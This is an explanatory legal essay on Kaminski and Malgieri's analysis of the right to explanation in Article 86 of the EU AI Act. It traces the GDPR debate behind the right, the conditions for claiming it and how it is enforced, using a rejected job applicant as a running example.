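# Kaminski and Malgieri on the Right to Explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act

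## The paper and the dispute it entered

Article 86 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on certain AI systems to make an important decision about them. Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri call their paper, *The Right to Explanation in the AI Act* (2026), a comprehensive analysis of that article. When Kaminski (2025) publicised the preprint, she concluded that the AI Act creates a "different" right to explanation from the one in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Legal scholars had argued for years over whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation at all, and Kaminski and Malgieri had both argued that it did.

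Kaminski is a law professor at the University of Colorado, where she directs the Privacy Initiative at Silicon Flatirons, a centre for technology policy. Malgieri works at Leiden University in the Netherlands. References sometimes date their paper to 2024, which is almost certainly a year too early. Colorado Law's *ICYMI* (2025), a bulletin of faculty news, listed it on 21 April 2025 as a posting on the preprint server SSRN, and it is number 25-9 in the university's series of legal research papers. The final version is a chapter in Malgieri, González Fuster and colleagues (2026), *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 728-page commentary that Hart Publishing published on 14 May 2026. Legal commentaries usually rely on court rulings, but there were none on Article 86, which under the Act's original timetable would not apply until August 2026. Any reading therefore had to rest on the article's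 wording, stated purposes and drafting history, and on related older law.

### The law around Article 86

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026 by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, describe it as product safety law at its core, like the EU's rules for toys, lifts and machinery. The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a short list of uses, such as social scoring, and most of its detailed rules concern "high-risk" systems.

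A system can count as high-risk under the AI Act in two ways, and Article 86 covers only the second. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU product laws already cover, such as a medical device. The second is to have a use that appears in Annex III, a binding list at the end of the Act with eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and courts and elections. Annex III includes software that ranks job applicants and software that scores a person's creditworthiness.

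The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system professionally, as an employer, a bank or a benefits office would. Most of the duties fall on the provider, who must, among other things, manage risks and the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and give the deployer enough information to interpret the system's output. Giving that information is also a kind of explanation, but Kaminski and Selbst distinguish it from Article 86 because one organisation owes it to another.

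The "affected person", the one the deployer turns down for a job or loan, hardly figures in this scheme. According to Kaminski and Selbst, the Act largely leaves individual rights to other laws such as the GDPR, and the institutions that enforce it are meant to monitor products on the market rather than hear fundamental rights cases. Article 86 is one of the few exceptions, and its drafters took some of its key phrases from the GDPR.

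### What the GDPR already provided

Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan application and no employee looks at the case. Article 22(1) GDPR gives the applicant a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented. When the bank relies on the contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires it to provide safeguards that at least let the applicant have a human intervene, state her point of view and contest the decision.

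Three separate articles govern what the bank must tell the applicant. Article 13 applies when the bank collects data from her, Article 14 when it gets them from somebody else, such as a credit agency, and Article 15 when she asks for access to her data. Cotogni (2024) notes in *The Explainability of Automated Decision-Making* that the three articles share the same wording on automated decisions. The bank must tell her that it makes such decisions and give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for her. Under the GDPR's predecessor, the Data Protection Directive of 1995, Cotogni writes, a person could put her point of view and learn about "the logic involved" but had no express right to contest the outcome or to bring in a human. The GDPR added those rights and the word "meaningful".

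None of these articles contains the word "explanation". The word appears in Recital 71, whose list of safeguards includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Sovrano (2021), in *Making Things Explainable vs Explaining*, compared the recital with Article 22 and found that the article omits both the explanation and a duty to provide "specific information".

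The omission mattered because recitals, the numbered statements of reasons at the front of a law, guide its interpretation without binding anyone. Kaminski and Selbst warn American lawyers not to dismiss them for that reason, since the EU's Court of Justice interprets legislation in light of its declared purpose. A recital can therefore settle what an unclear phrase in an article means, but it is much harder to use one to add a safeguard that the article leaves out. But Article 22(3) introduces its list of safeguards with "at least", so others could belong there too, and both sides therefore had an argument.

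### The dispute of 2016 to 2019

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman began the dispute in 2016 with a short paper for a machine-learning workshop in New York, "EU regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a 'right to explanation'". They told computer scientists that the GDPR would in effect give people a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They suggested that an adequate explanation would at least show how the input features relate to the prediction. The claim that the GDPR created such a right spread widely among engineers. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an introduction to the technical field, presents the right as one the GDPR had added in Articles 13, 14 and 22, with doubts only about how it would work in practice.

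Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi answered in 2017 with a paper whose title begins "Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist". They examined the possible legal bases in the GDPR in turn. They argued that Article 22 read together with Recital 71 did not create the right, because only the recital mentions an explanation and recitals are not binding. The European Parliament had proposed putting an explanation into the article itself, but the negotiators left it in the recital, apparently by choice. They also rejected Articles 13 and 14 as a basis, because these require a data controller, such as a bank, to inform people around the time it obtains their data, usually before there is any decision to explain.

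Article 15 was harder for Wachter and her colleagues to account for, because an applicant can ask for access after the refusal. They relied on the wording it shares with Articles 13 and 14, on the forward-looking phrase "envisaged consequences", and on national courts' narrow reading of the equivalent right under the 1995 Directive. They argued that the GDPR gave people a right to be told how a system works in general, but not why it had produced a particular result.

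Later in 2017, Andrew Selbst (who went on to write the American's guide with Kaminski) and Julia Powles attacked that distinction. They argued that information about the logic is already an explanation of the decision. If a credit model always gives the same output for the same input, someone who has a full account of the model and her own data can work out why she got her result. They added that "meaningful" has to mean meaningful to the person concerned, who needs the information to use her other rights. The first argument is logically sound, but few loan applicants could do anything with a full account of a credit model. The second seems stronger, because it starts from a word in the binding text and reads it in a way that gives it a practical effect.

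Malgieri entered the debate the same year with Giovanni Comandé. Their title, which begins "Why a right to legibility of automated decision-making exists", is a direct reply to Wachter and her colleagues. They used "legibility" to mean that people must be able both to get the information (transparency) and to understand it by themselves (comprehensibility). They read the articles on information and Article 22 as one system, whereas Wachter and her colleagues had tested each basis separately.

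Kaminski's "The Right to Explanation, Explained" followed in 2019. She found several layers of transparency in the GDPR. In her view, the information individuals should receive depends on what the law entitles them to do next, above all to contest the decision. It is hard to contest a refusal without knowing the grounds for it. She described the result as "a version of algorithmic due process", a phrase that *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes in its account of the debate.

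Some of the scepticism was practical. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) recounts that Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned against the "illusion of a legal right". Many scholars, according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, also pointed out that a large share of automated decisions fall outside the GDPR's rules. If a bank employee genuinely reviews the software's recommendation before refusing a loan, for example, Article 22 may not apply. That objection holds whether or not the right exists. In February 2025 the Court of Justice recognised a right to an explanation of specific automated decisions, as Radtke observes in *Right to explanation*, contrary to what Wachter and her colleagues had argued. It found the right in Article 15, which had always been the weakest part of their case.

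Kaminski announced the AI Act preprint as "The Right to Explanation in the EU AI Act, Explained", which clearly echoes her 2019 title. The task is also similar. Kaminski and Selbst summarise the chapter as an analysis of when and how the new right applies and how it interacts with the GDPR's. This is the older method of reading neighbouring provisions together, now applied across two laws. Kaminski and Malgieri had previously written a paper together on impact assessments under the GDPR, which argued for "multi-layered" explanations, some for the public and some for the individual.

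Meanwhile the AI Act itself had come to contain language close to theirs. Article 86 calls for "clear and meaningful" explanations, which is not far from what Malgieri and Comandé meant by legibility. Recital 171, which AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) quotes, gives the purpose of the explanation as a basis on which affected persons can exercise their rights, and that is very nearly Kaminski's argument about contestation. (Whether the drafters had read either of them is another matter.)

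### How Article 86 came about

The European Commission left a right to explanation out of its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. AlgoSoc finds the reasons in the accompanying memorandum. The Commission expected testing, risk management and human oversight to prevent most erroneous or biased decisions. Where prevention failed, it expected the Act's transparency and traceability requirements to make redress possible, presumably through existing EU and national law. This reasoning is coherent for a product safety law, but it serves a refused applicant less well, because the provider, the deployer and the authorities hold the documents that would show what went wrong.

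Europe's data protection regulators objected within two months. In a joint opinion of June 2021, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, called the missing reference to affected individuals a "blind spot". They urged the legislators to set out rights and remedies for people subject to AI systems, specifically mentioning a right to explanation. Kaminski and Selbst treat Article 86 as a consequence of that opinion. They are probably right about where the idea got its official backing, but the connection is less direct, because civil society groups were asking for the same thing and the European Parliament did not write a right to explanation into its negotiating position until June 2023.

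The Parliament's version gave people a right to "request" an explanation from the deployer, and the word remained after negotiations between the Parliament, the Commission and the member states' governments. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation* points out that it was still in the draft in February 2024, although an EU press release had promised a right to explanation the year before. The paper objects that a right to request is worth almost nothing, since anyone can already ask Google to pay off their mortgage and Google can ignore them. AlgoSoc was still quoting "request" in late April 2024. The adopted Act uses "obtain", as quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), so the change must have come very late, probably in the last legal revision of the text.

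How much the change in wording mattered is debatable. A court might well have read a duty to answer into the weaker wording, since a right to ask would serve no purpose if nobody had to answer. Because the text says "obtain", the affected person does not have to win that argument first. Article 15 GDPR and the disputed line of Recital 71 use the same verb. The legislature had now put into a binding article, at least for some decisions, what it had left in a recital eight years earlier.

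The Act puts the right in an odd place. The consolidated text behind the European Commission's *Article 86* page lists it under "Remedies", in a chapter on post-market monitoring and market surveillance, and Kaminski and Selbst count it among the Act's ad hoc elements. AlgoSoc remarks that the right arrived with little discussion of its implications, while disputes over banned uses and generative AI drew more attention. Academics were soon debating the right's usefulness more than its existence. Nannini subtitled *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* "So What?", and Nnawuchi and George (2024) called their critique *A grand entrance without a blueprint*.

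## Which decisions give a right to an explanation

Whether a person has a right to an explanation depends mostly on six conditions in Article 86(1). The person must be subject to a decision that a deployer took on the basis of an AI system's output. The system must be a high-risk one listed in Annex III, but not under point 2, which covers critical infrastructure. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and she must consider that it has an adverse impact on her health, safety or fundamental rights.

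Recruitment is a convenient test case for these because point 4(a) of Annex III lists it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical process. Software extracts information from CVs and the job description, converts it into lists of numbers it can compare, then scores and ranks the applicants. Recruiters review a shortlist and make the final decision.

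Suppose a company receives 400 applications for a bookkeeping job and ranks them with software of this kind, bought from a vendor. The recruiter reads the top 30 and rejects everyone else, including a woman ranked 212th. If the woman believes the ranking discriminated against her, she meets all six conditions and can demand an explanation from the company once Article 86 applies. A small change in the facts can remove this right.

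### Who asks and who has to answer

The Act does not define "affected person". Someone who applies for a job in her own name clearly qualifies, and she need not be applying to become an employee. The employment category in the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems also includes freelancers and other self-employed people, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

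It is less clear whether she has the right if she bids for the work through her own company. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a report for Austria's social affairs ministry, sets out both sides. It cites the commentator Hartmann, who thinks that only natural persons hold the right, partly because the neighbouring Article 85 expressly mentions legal persons and Article 86 does not. The argument for including companies is that the legislators expressly limited "persons" to natural persons in part of Article 27 but not in Article 86. The report advises assuming that companies have the right, and Nizioł's *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure* (2025) also includes them. The dispute probably matters less than it seems, because most entries in Annex III, including those on recruitment and credit scoring, cover only systems that assess natural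 persons, so a company will usually fail the Annex III condition anyway.

The employer in the example is the deployer, even though a vendor built the software. A family that used the software to choose a nanny would not be a deployer, because its use would not be professional.

Article 86 is harder to apply when an employer outsources screening. If a recruitment agency runs the software and discards the low-ranked applicants itself, the agency has made a decision and owes the explanation. But if it sends every application to the employer with a score attached, the agency uses the system while the employer makes the decision. Hospes and colleagues discuss the same problem where a credit reference agency sells a score to a mobile phone company. They think the phone company's customer can probably claim against the credit agency, because the score prepares the final decision. That result is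 sensible but fits the wording badly, because Article 86 treats the output and the decision as separate, and a score looks much more like an output.

### How much the output has to count

Article 86(1) covers a decision taken "on the basis of" the system's output, whereas Recital 171 uses the stricter phrase "based mainly upon". Under either wording, the right can apply even when a human makes the final decision.

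The applicant who came 212th has a right to an explanation under both phrases, because the recruiter never opened her application. If the recruiter instead reads all 400 applications and weighs the software's score alongside qualifications, references and cover letters, and a better score would have put the applicant on the shortlist, the recruiter has arguably decided on the basis of the output. But it is hard to argue that she relied mainly on it. In such mixed cases, whether the applicant has a right depends on which phrase applies. If the recruiter makes up her mind before she looks at the scores, the applicant has no right under either phrase.

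Commentators disagree about the mixed cases. According to Hospes and colleagues, Feiler and Forgó would exclude decisions that the system only partly prepares. Hospes and colleagues would include any decision whose content and outcome the system significantly influenced, provided that its output did not play a merely subordinate role. They rely on the rule that a recital cannot override an article, which the Court of Justice restated in 2023 in *Commission v CK Telecoms*, a merger case. But the rule only forbids using a recital to support a reading "clearly contrary" to the article's wording, and "mainly" in Recital 171 could just as well clarify "on the basis of" in the article. Hospes and colleagues themselves use Recital 171 to clarify the article when they argue that the right covers only negative effects.

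The broader reading still seems better. Article 6(3) already excludes from the high-risk category many systems that do not materially influence decisions. If the output also had to be the main basis of each decision, a system could matter enough to count as high-risk and yet leave many of the people it affects without an explanation. Article 86 also requires the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure, which makes most sense if that role can vary.

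On both readings, the applicant would have difficulty proving that she has a right to an explanation. She cannot see how the recruiter used the score, which is part of what she wants explained. If the company could refuse simply by asserting that the score was not decisive, she would need the explanation to prove that she was entitled to it. A lower threshold reduces this problem but does not remove it.

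### Which systems count, and how Article 6(3) removes some

For the right to apply, the system must first be an AI system as the Act defines it, which means that it infers from its input how to generate an output. Suppose the company replaced its software with a simple filter that rejects everyone without a certain certificate. Because a human would have written the whole rule, rejected applicants would almost certainly lose the right to an explanation, even though they might know just as little about why they were rejected.

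High-risk status then depends largely on the purpose the provider intended for the system, as shown in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. This matters if the recruiter pastes the CVs into a general-purpose chatbot. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system would be high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the marketing encourages them. Even if the provider has properly excluded recruitment, a company that changes the system's purpose to recruitment can become its provider under Article 25. The applicant may therefore keep her right to an explanation in both cases, although the guidelines are a non-binding draft.

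Article 6(3) takes some systems back out of the high-risk category although their use appears in Annex III. It applies where a system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The provider must show that the system does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of a human activity that is already complete
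- detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
- performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

None of these exempts a provider whose system profiles people. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work. Software that scores job applicants does roughly that, so the exemption should not apply in the original example. Angene (2026) notes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool which materially influences employment decisions may be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision.

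But suppose the software only converts CVs into a uniform layout, and the recruiter reads them all. That is probably a narrow procedural task. If so, the system is not high-risk and, as Nizioł points out, Article 86 does not apply. The applicant does not have the right to an explanation under that article, even if the software garbled her employment history and the recruiter rejected her because of it.

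The provider makes this assessment first, and the applicant has no part in it. According to *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), on the legal blog Data Protection Report, the provider must document which condition applies and why the system does no profiling, and must register the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities supervise the result. A mistaken assessment should not end the applicant's right to an explanation, because the Act, not the provider's opinion, determines whether a system is high-risk. In practice, though, she would have to challenge a technical document she has probably never seen.

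The scope of the right can also change without an amendment to Article 86. The Commission can use delegated acts (a form of secondary legislation) to add uses to Annex III, remove them, or alter the Article 6(3) conditions.

### The effect on the applicant

The phrase "legal effects or similarly significantly affects" comes almost unchanged from Article 22 GDPR. A legal effect, in Nizioł's account, is the creation, change or end of a legal relationship. Rejecting a job applicant does none of these in the ordinary case, so the applicant would rely on the second half of the phrase. She has good support for that in Recital 71 GDPR, which gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of a decision with a similarly significant effect. If the company interviewed all 400 applicants and used the ranking only to decide the order, the effect would normally be too small. (It might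 be large enough if the company filled the job before her turn came.)

The last condition is unusual because the Act leaves it partly to the affected person's judgment. Affected persons must "consider" the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Nizioł treats this as a subjective assessment. Since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights covers so much, she concludes that the right to an explanation could reach almost every decision made with a high-risk system. Hospes and colleagues are more cautious, saying only that the person's perspective is relevant.

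The applicant should meet this condition easily. She might suspect that the software marked her down for the years she spent caring for a child, which would raise the right to non-discrimination. Requiring her to prove discrimination at this stage would make little sense, because the explanation is supposed to help her find out whether it happened. But she must still point to an impact on at least one of the three protected interests, and complaining only that the rejection email was curt would not do that.

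Whether purely financial losses count is more contested. Hospes and colleagues report that Hartmann doubts they do, unless they come with a legal effect. Others reply that a serious financial loss can interfere with fundamental rights, and Recital 5 of the Act mentions economic harm. The dispute matters more for insurance prices than for jobs, because the Charter separately protects the freedom to choose an occupation.

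The successful applicant probably has no right to learn why the system ranked her first. Hospes and colleagues think only negative effects count, though they recommend a broader interpretation in case of doubt.

### Exceptions in other laws

Under Article 86(2), the right does not apply to uses of AI systems for which EU law, or national law that complies with EU law, provides exceptions or restrictions. Hospes and colleagues read this as allowing exceptions for particular subjects or sectors. If the employer in the example were a police force, national law might restrict what it has to reveal about its vetting software. A private company could not limit what it has to reveal by promising its vendor confidentiality, because a contract is not a law.

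The provision gives no list of acceptable reasons, so most of the limits on national exceptions must come from elsewhere in EU law, above all from the Charter's requirement that restrictions on rights be necessary and proportionate. The closest guide is a GDPR case. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the ruling of February 2025, the Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access to personal data whenever it would endanger a business secret. A similarly blanket exception to Article 86 would be vulnerable for the same reason. (Article 86(3), the priority clause, separately removes the right where other EU law already provides it.)

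### When the right applies

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, the general start date in Article 113. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force. For Annex III systems, it postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027. Those sections contain the classification rules and most of the duties for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no amendment to it.

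One can argue that the right has applied since August, because the legislators chose which parts of the Act to delay and did not include Chapter IX. Annex III already exists, so anyone can check whether it lists recruitment software.

The argument for waiting seems stronger. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and only Article 6, which is in the postponed Section 1, classifies listed systems as high-risk. Article 6 also contains the exemptions, so if the right applied before Article 6 did, it would cover more systems now than after December 2027. The legislators are very unlikely to have wanted that. Deployers would also have to explain systems before the Act requires providers to give them the information needed to interpret the output.

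No court ruling or Commission guidance settles when the right begins. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 describe the delay as covering Article 6(2) and the "corresponding obligations", which could include the duty to explain, but they do not mention Article 86. In November 2024, a court in Sofia referred questions on Article 86(1) to the Court of Justice in a dispute between Yettel Bulgaria and a consumer. But the first question in the Official Journal's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski rayonen sad* (2025) concerns what the consumer may learn, not when the right begins. An applicant whom a company rejects in December 2026 can invoke Article 86, but the company has a good argument for refusing to explain.

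Older software may be exempt for much longer. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. The cut-off was originally 2 August 2026, and the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendment also clarified this grace period. "Operators" includes deployers, so on its face this exemption covers the duty to explain. If the company bought its screening software in 2025 and the vendor never significantly redesigns it, the applicant may have no right to an explanation even in 2028. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

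## What must be explained, and how the right is enforced

A person who meets the conditions in Article 86 can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The rejected bookkeeper needs the first to learn that software ranked her 212th and that nobody at the company read her application. She also needs the second, because her rank alone doesn't show that the company wanted more experience.

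### The two parts of the explanation

To explain the system's role in the procedure, the company has to tell her what the software did, at what stage, and how the recruiter used the result. The company can do this without any knowledge of machine learning, because it chose the procedure.

The main elements are those of the whole decision, which can include more than the software's output. If the recruiter had opened the application and rejected it because the applicant asked for too high a salary, her salary request would be a main element even though the software had nothing to do with it. In the example, the rejection followed from the ranking, so the main elements must include whatever lowered her score. Otherwise the company could tell her only that she ranked too low, which restates the decision. The company can leave out minor factors because the explanation has to cover only the main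 elements.

The Act does not define "clear and meaningful". The best guide is Recital 171, which ties the explanation to the exercise of the person's rights. These almost certainly include rights outside the AI Act, since the Act itself gives individuals very few. Kaminski argued in 2019 that people need information to exercise their rights under the GDPR: "If one has a right to correction, one needs to see errors" (quoted by the European consumer organisation BEUC in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026).

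If that principle carries over to Article 86, what the bookkeeper must be told depends on what she could do next. To correct a mistake in her employment history, she needs to see the dates the software extracted from her CV. To claim discrimination, she needs to know whether the years she spent caring for a child lowered her score. To complain about poor human oversight, she needs to know the recruiter stopped reading after 30 applications.

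### Explaining a model, an output or a decision

An explanation of a model describes how it treats everyone, for instance that recent experience usually counts for half of the score. An explanation of an output describes why one applicant got her score. The two can differ a good deal. Górski's *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) gives the example of a credit model that generally gives income half of the weight, although one applicant's credit history decided her case. Article 86 is titled "Right to explanation of individual decision-making" in the European Commission's consolidated text, so a general description of the model will rarely be enough.

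A justification, by contrast, gives reasons why the decision was acceptable, such as that the job requires a payroll certificate and the company asked every applicant for one. Górski argues that people need a legal justification as well as a technical explanation. Engineers developed most explanation methods to find faults in their own models, and when researchers showed the results to lawyers, the lawyers were unsure how to interpret them. He compares the bank with a judge. Nobody expects a judge to describe the brain activity behind a ruling, but a judge who relies on an expert cannot simply write that the expert decided the case.

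Górski's example is credit scoring, and he relies on EU consumer credit law because he thinks the priority clause excludes Article 86 there. His argument applies to recruitment only by analogy. It is also weak because a company can write a respectable justification after the event. If the software marked the bookkeeper down for her career break, a paragraph about the importance of payroll certificates would hide the fact she most needs. Górski suggests that language models could draft these justifications, but acknowledges that they can invent facts. A justification is therefore useful only alongside an accurate account of what affected the score.

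Suppose the company replies that it uses modern software to support its recruitment, that a trained recruiter reviewed the results and that other candidates matched the role more closely. Even if all of this is true, the applicant cannot tell whether anyone read her application or what to challenge.

In an adequate reply, the company would tell her that the software scored all 400 applications against the job advertisement, that the recruiter opened only the top 30, and that hers was not among them. It would give her the information the software took from her CV and tell her that her score fell mainly because the software found no payroll certificate and ignored the jobs she held before her career break. It would also explain why it considers the certificate and recent experience relevant to the work. She could then point out that she does have the certificate, under another name, or ask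 a lawyer whether the treatment of her break amounts to indirect sex discrimination. She would not need the source code or anyone else's CV.

### How the information reaches the applicant

The company can write that second reply only if its vendor has supplied enough information. Article 13 requires the vendor to supply it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) notes that the instructions for use must include, "where applicable", the characteristics of the system that are relevant to explaining its output. Article 14 also requires the vendor to design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes interpreting its output correctly.

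Article 26 requires the company, as deployer, to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The company must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Article 86 adds the duty to explain a particular decision.

The information can get lost at each stage. The vendor's instructions describe the software in general, and if the software produces only a ranking, the recruiter has nothing to pass on about an individual applicant. The Act gives the company no express right to make the vendor investigate a single result, so a careful employer would write that right into the purchase contract. Article 86 sets no deadline for a request, but after six months the company may have deleted the logs it would need to answer. An applicant who overlooks the notice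 about the software will probably never ask for an explanation.

Some of these failures reflect conflicts of interest rather than carelessness. Nannini's 2024 framework maps what providers, deployers, oversight bodies and affected people stand to gain or lose from transparency. A vendor has reason to protect its commercial secrets and may worry that applicants will learn to game the score. The employer owes the explanation but depends on the vendor for much of its content.

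### When the technical explanation misleads

Even a cooperative vendor may supply something that the recruiter misunderstands. One of the most common explanation methods, SHAP, divides a model's prediction for one person among the inputs. For a prediction f(x) with d inputs,

f(x) = average prediction + Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φ_d,

where each Φ is the SHAP value of one input. A negative value means that the input pulled this prediction below the average.

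SHAP values for a patient and for similar patients do not establish how a model's prediction would change if only that patient's age changed. Günther and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease in a 43-year-old, whose SHAP value for age is −0.22. A plot of other patients shows values between about −0.3 and −0.1 around that age, and zero for a 53-year-old. From this, the doctor might well conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older. But in one of the paper's counterexamples, the SHAP values for age rise among similar patients, while the model's prediction for one patient falls when only the age changes.

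The reason is that a change in age can also change the SHAP values of the other inputs. For example, the value for chest pain during exercise ranged from 0.3 to 0.5 among the similar patients who had that symptom. The doctor's reading is reliable only if the model is additive, meaning that each input's contribution doesn't depend on the others, and few complex models are additive.

A simplified version of the recruitment software shows the same problem. Suppose it gives every applicant 60 points, then deducts 20 from anyone who has both a career break and no certificate. If half of the applicants have a break and half, independently, lack the certificate, a quarter of them lose the points and the average score is 55. The bookkeeper scores 40, which is 15 below average, and SHAP divides the difference equally: −7.5 for the break and −7.5 for the missing certificate. Without the break she would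 have scored 60, which is 20 points more, but she would naturally think from the SHAP values that the break lowered her score by only 7.5.

Counterfactual explanations, which tell people what change would have reversed the result, seem easier to understand but have a similar problem. In an example from Günther and colleagues, a bank advises a 32-year-old loan applicant to increase her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. By the time she has saved the money, she is two years older and her income has changed, so a complex model might refuse her again.

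They propose that providers attach an "explanation card" to each explanation, stating when the natural reading of the explanation is correct. One of their cards, for a model trained on German credit data, contains advice to an applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, the advice stays valid if she saves more but may fail if she opens a checking account or changes jobs. For SHAP, the card shows how far the prediction can actually move when one input changes, and if the range is wide, the doctor should not rely on the plot. They suggest that providers could supply these cards under Article 13 and that deployers could use them to write the Article 86 explanation. The proposal is sensible, but they leave it to future user studies to test whether the cards prevent misunderstandings.

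### What BEUC would require

BEUC wants deployers to disclose the system's purpose, the types of personal data and the specific data it used, any other inputs, and how these led to the outcome. Most of this fits the wording of Article 86. The company in the example could hardly explain the main elements of the rejection without this information.

BEUC also thinks an explanation should help people spot breaches of the Act, such as biased data, inadequate validation or a lack of human oversight. The company can tell the bookkeeper about its own oversight, but it may know very little about the vendor's training data. The software's testing is also hard to describe as a "main element" of her rejection. Recital 171 supports BEUC's aim, but a recital can broaden the meaning of that phrase only so far.

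It also wants official guidelines to make deployers explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse one. Prompt reasons would be particularly useful because a company could dispute so much about the conditions for the right. But a right "to obtain" an explanation suggests that the person has to ask for it, and guidelines cannot create a new duty. BEUC itself says that legislators should consider clarifying the law if guidelines are not enough.

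### Complaints, fines and court cases

If the company refuses or sends a reply that explains nothing, the bookkeeper can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. BEUC recommends this as the next step after an Article 86 request. Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain. The authority must take the complaint into account in its market surveillance and follow its own procedures, but Article 85 does not entitle her to a decision on her case.

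Her complaint would go to a national authority. The European Commission's AI Office has opened complaint routes for certain systems, but according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, national authorities deal with the rest. An authority may be able to find out much more than she can because, as Górski points out, the Act allows market surveillance authorities to obtain source code.

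The Act sets no specific fine for failing to explain. Article 99(4), which sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, lists the deployer's duties under Article 26 but not the duty in Article 86. A company that also failed to tell applicants about the software could be fined for that. Article 99(1) also requires member states to set penalties for infringements of the Act, so national law could punish a breach of Article 86, and the consequences may differ between countries. Oddly, Article 99(5) provides for fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for misleading an authority in reply to a request, but does not cover misleading the applicant.

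She could also go to court. According to Recital 170, EU and national law already provide effective remedies, and a right "to obtain from the deployer" seems precise enough for a judge to order an explanation. Few people would sue for an explanation alone, and it is probably more useful to her as evidence. Grozdanovski, a legal scholar at the University of Liège, examines how applicants can obtain evidence of discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment, including under the EU's equality directives. Under those directives, if a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that EU law gave a rejected job applicant no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, but that a refusal to disclose anything could count as evidence. Article 86 gives the bookkeeper a right to some of the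 facts, and a company that ignored her request might strengthen her case.

Collective actions are less likely to help the job applicant. As BEUC had urged in 2022, Article 110 adds the AI Act to the Representative Actions Directive, which allows approved organisations to sue over infringements that harm consumers' collective interests. That could work well for bank customers who all receive the same empty explanation. The job applicant is probably not a consumer, so she would have to rely on a trade union or an equality body, where national law allows them to act.

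### Demková's criticism

Simona Demková, who like Malgieri works at Leiden University, argued in *The AI Act's Right to Explanation* (MediaLaws, October 2024) that the right was close to useless as written. Her example is an officer who refuses a traveller entry to the EU after a search in ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system. The officer could explain that the search produced a match and that someone checked the AI output manually. Demková thinks this would most likely satisfy Article 86, although the traveller would learn nothing useful for her defence. The officer could not say whether the match resulted from discriminatory profiling, because only the provider has that information, and Article 86 does not mention the provider. She also calls the right to complain under Article 85 "insignificant".

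Demková proposes two solutions that rely on how Article 86 is interpreted. The first is to read it together with the provider's duties, so that deployers can, and sometimes must, ask the provider to explain a result. In her example, the officer would consult Frontex, the EU's border agency. The second is to read Article 86 with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 41 of the Charter requires public authorities to give reasons, and Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy in court. An explanation would then have to be good enough for the traveller to decide whether to appeal and for a judge to review the refusal.

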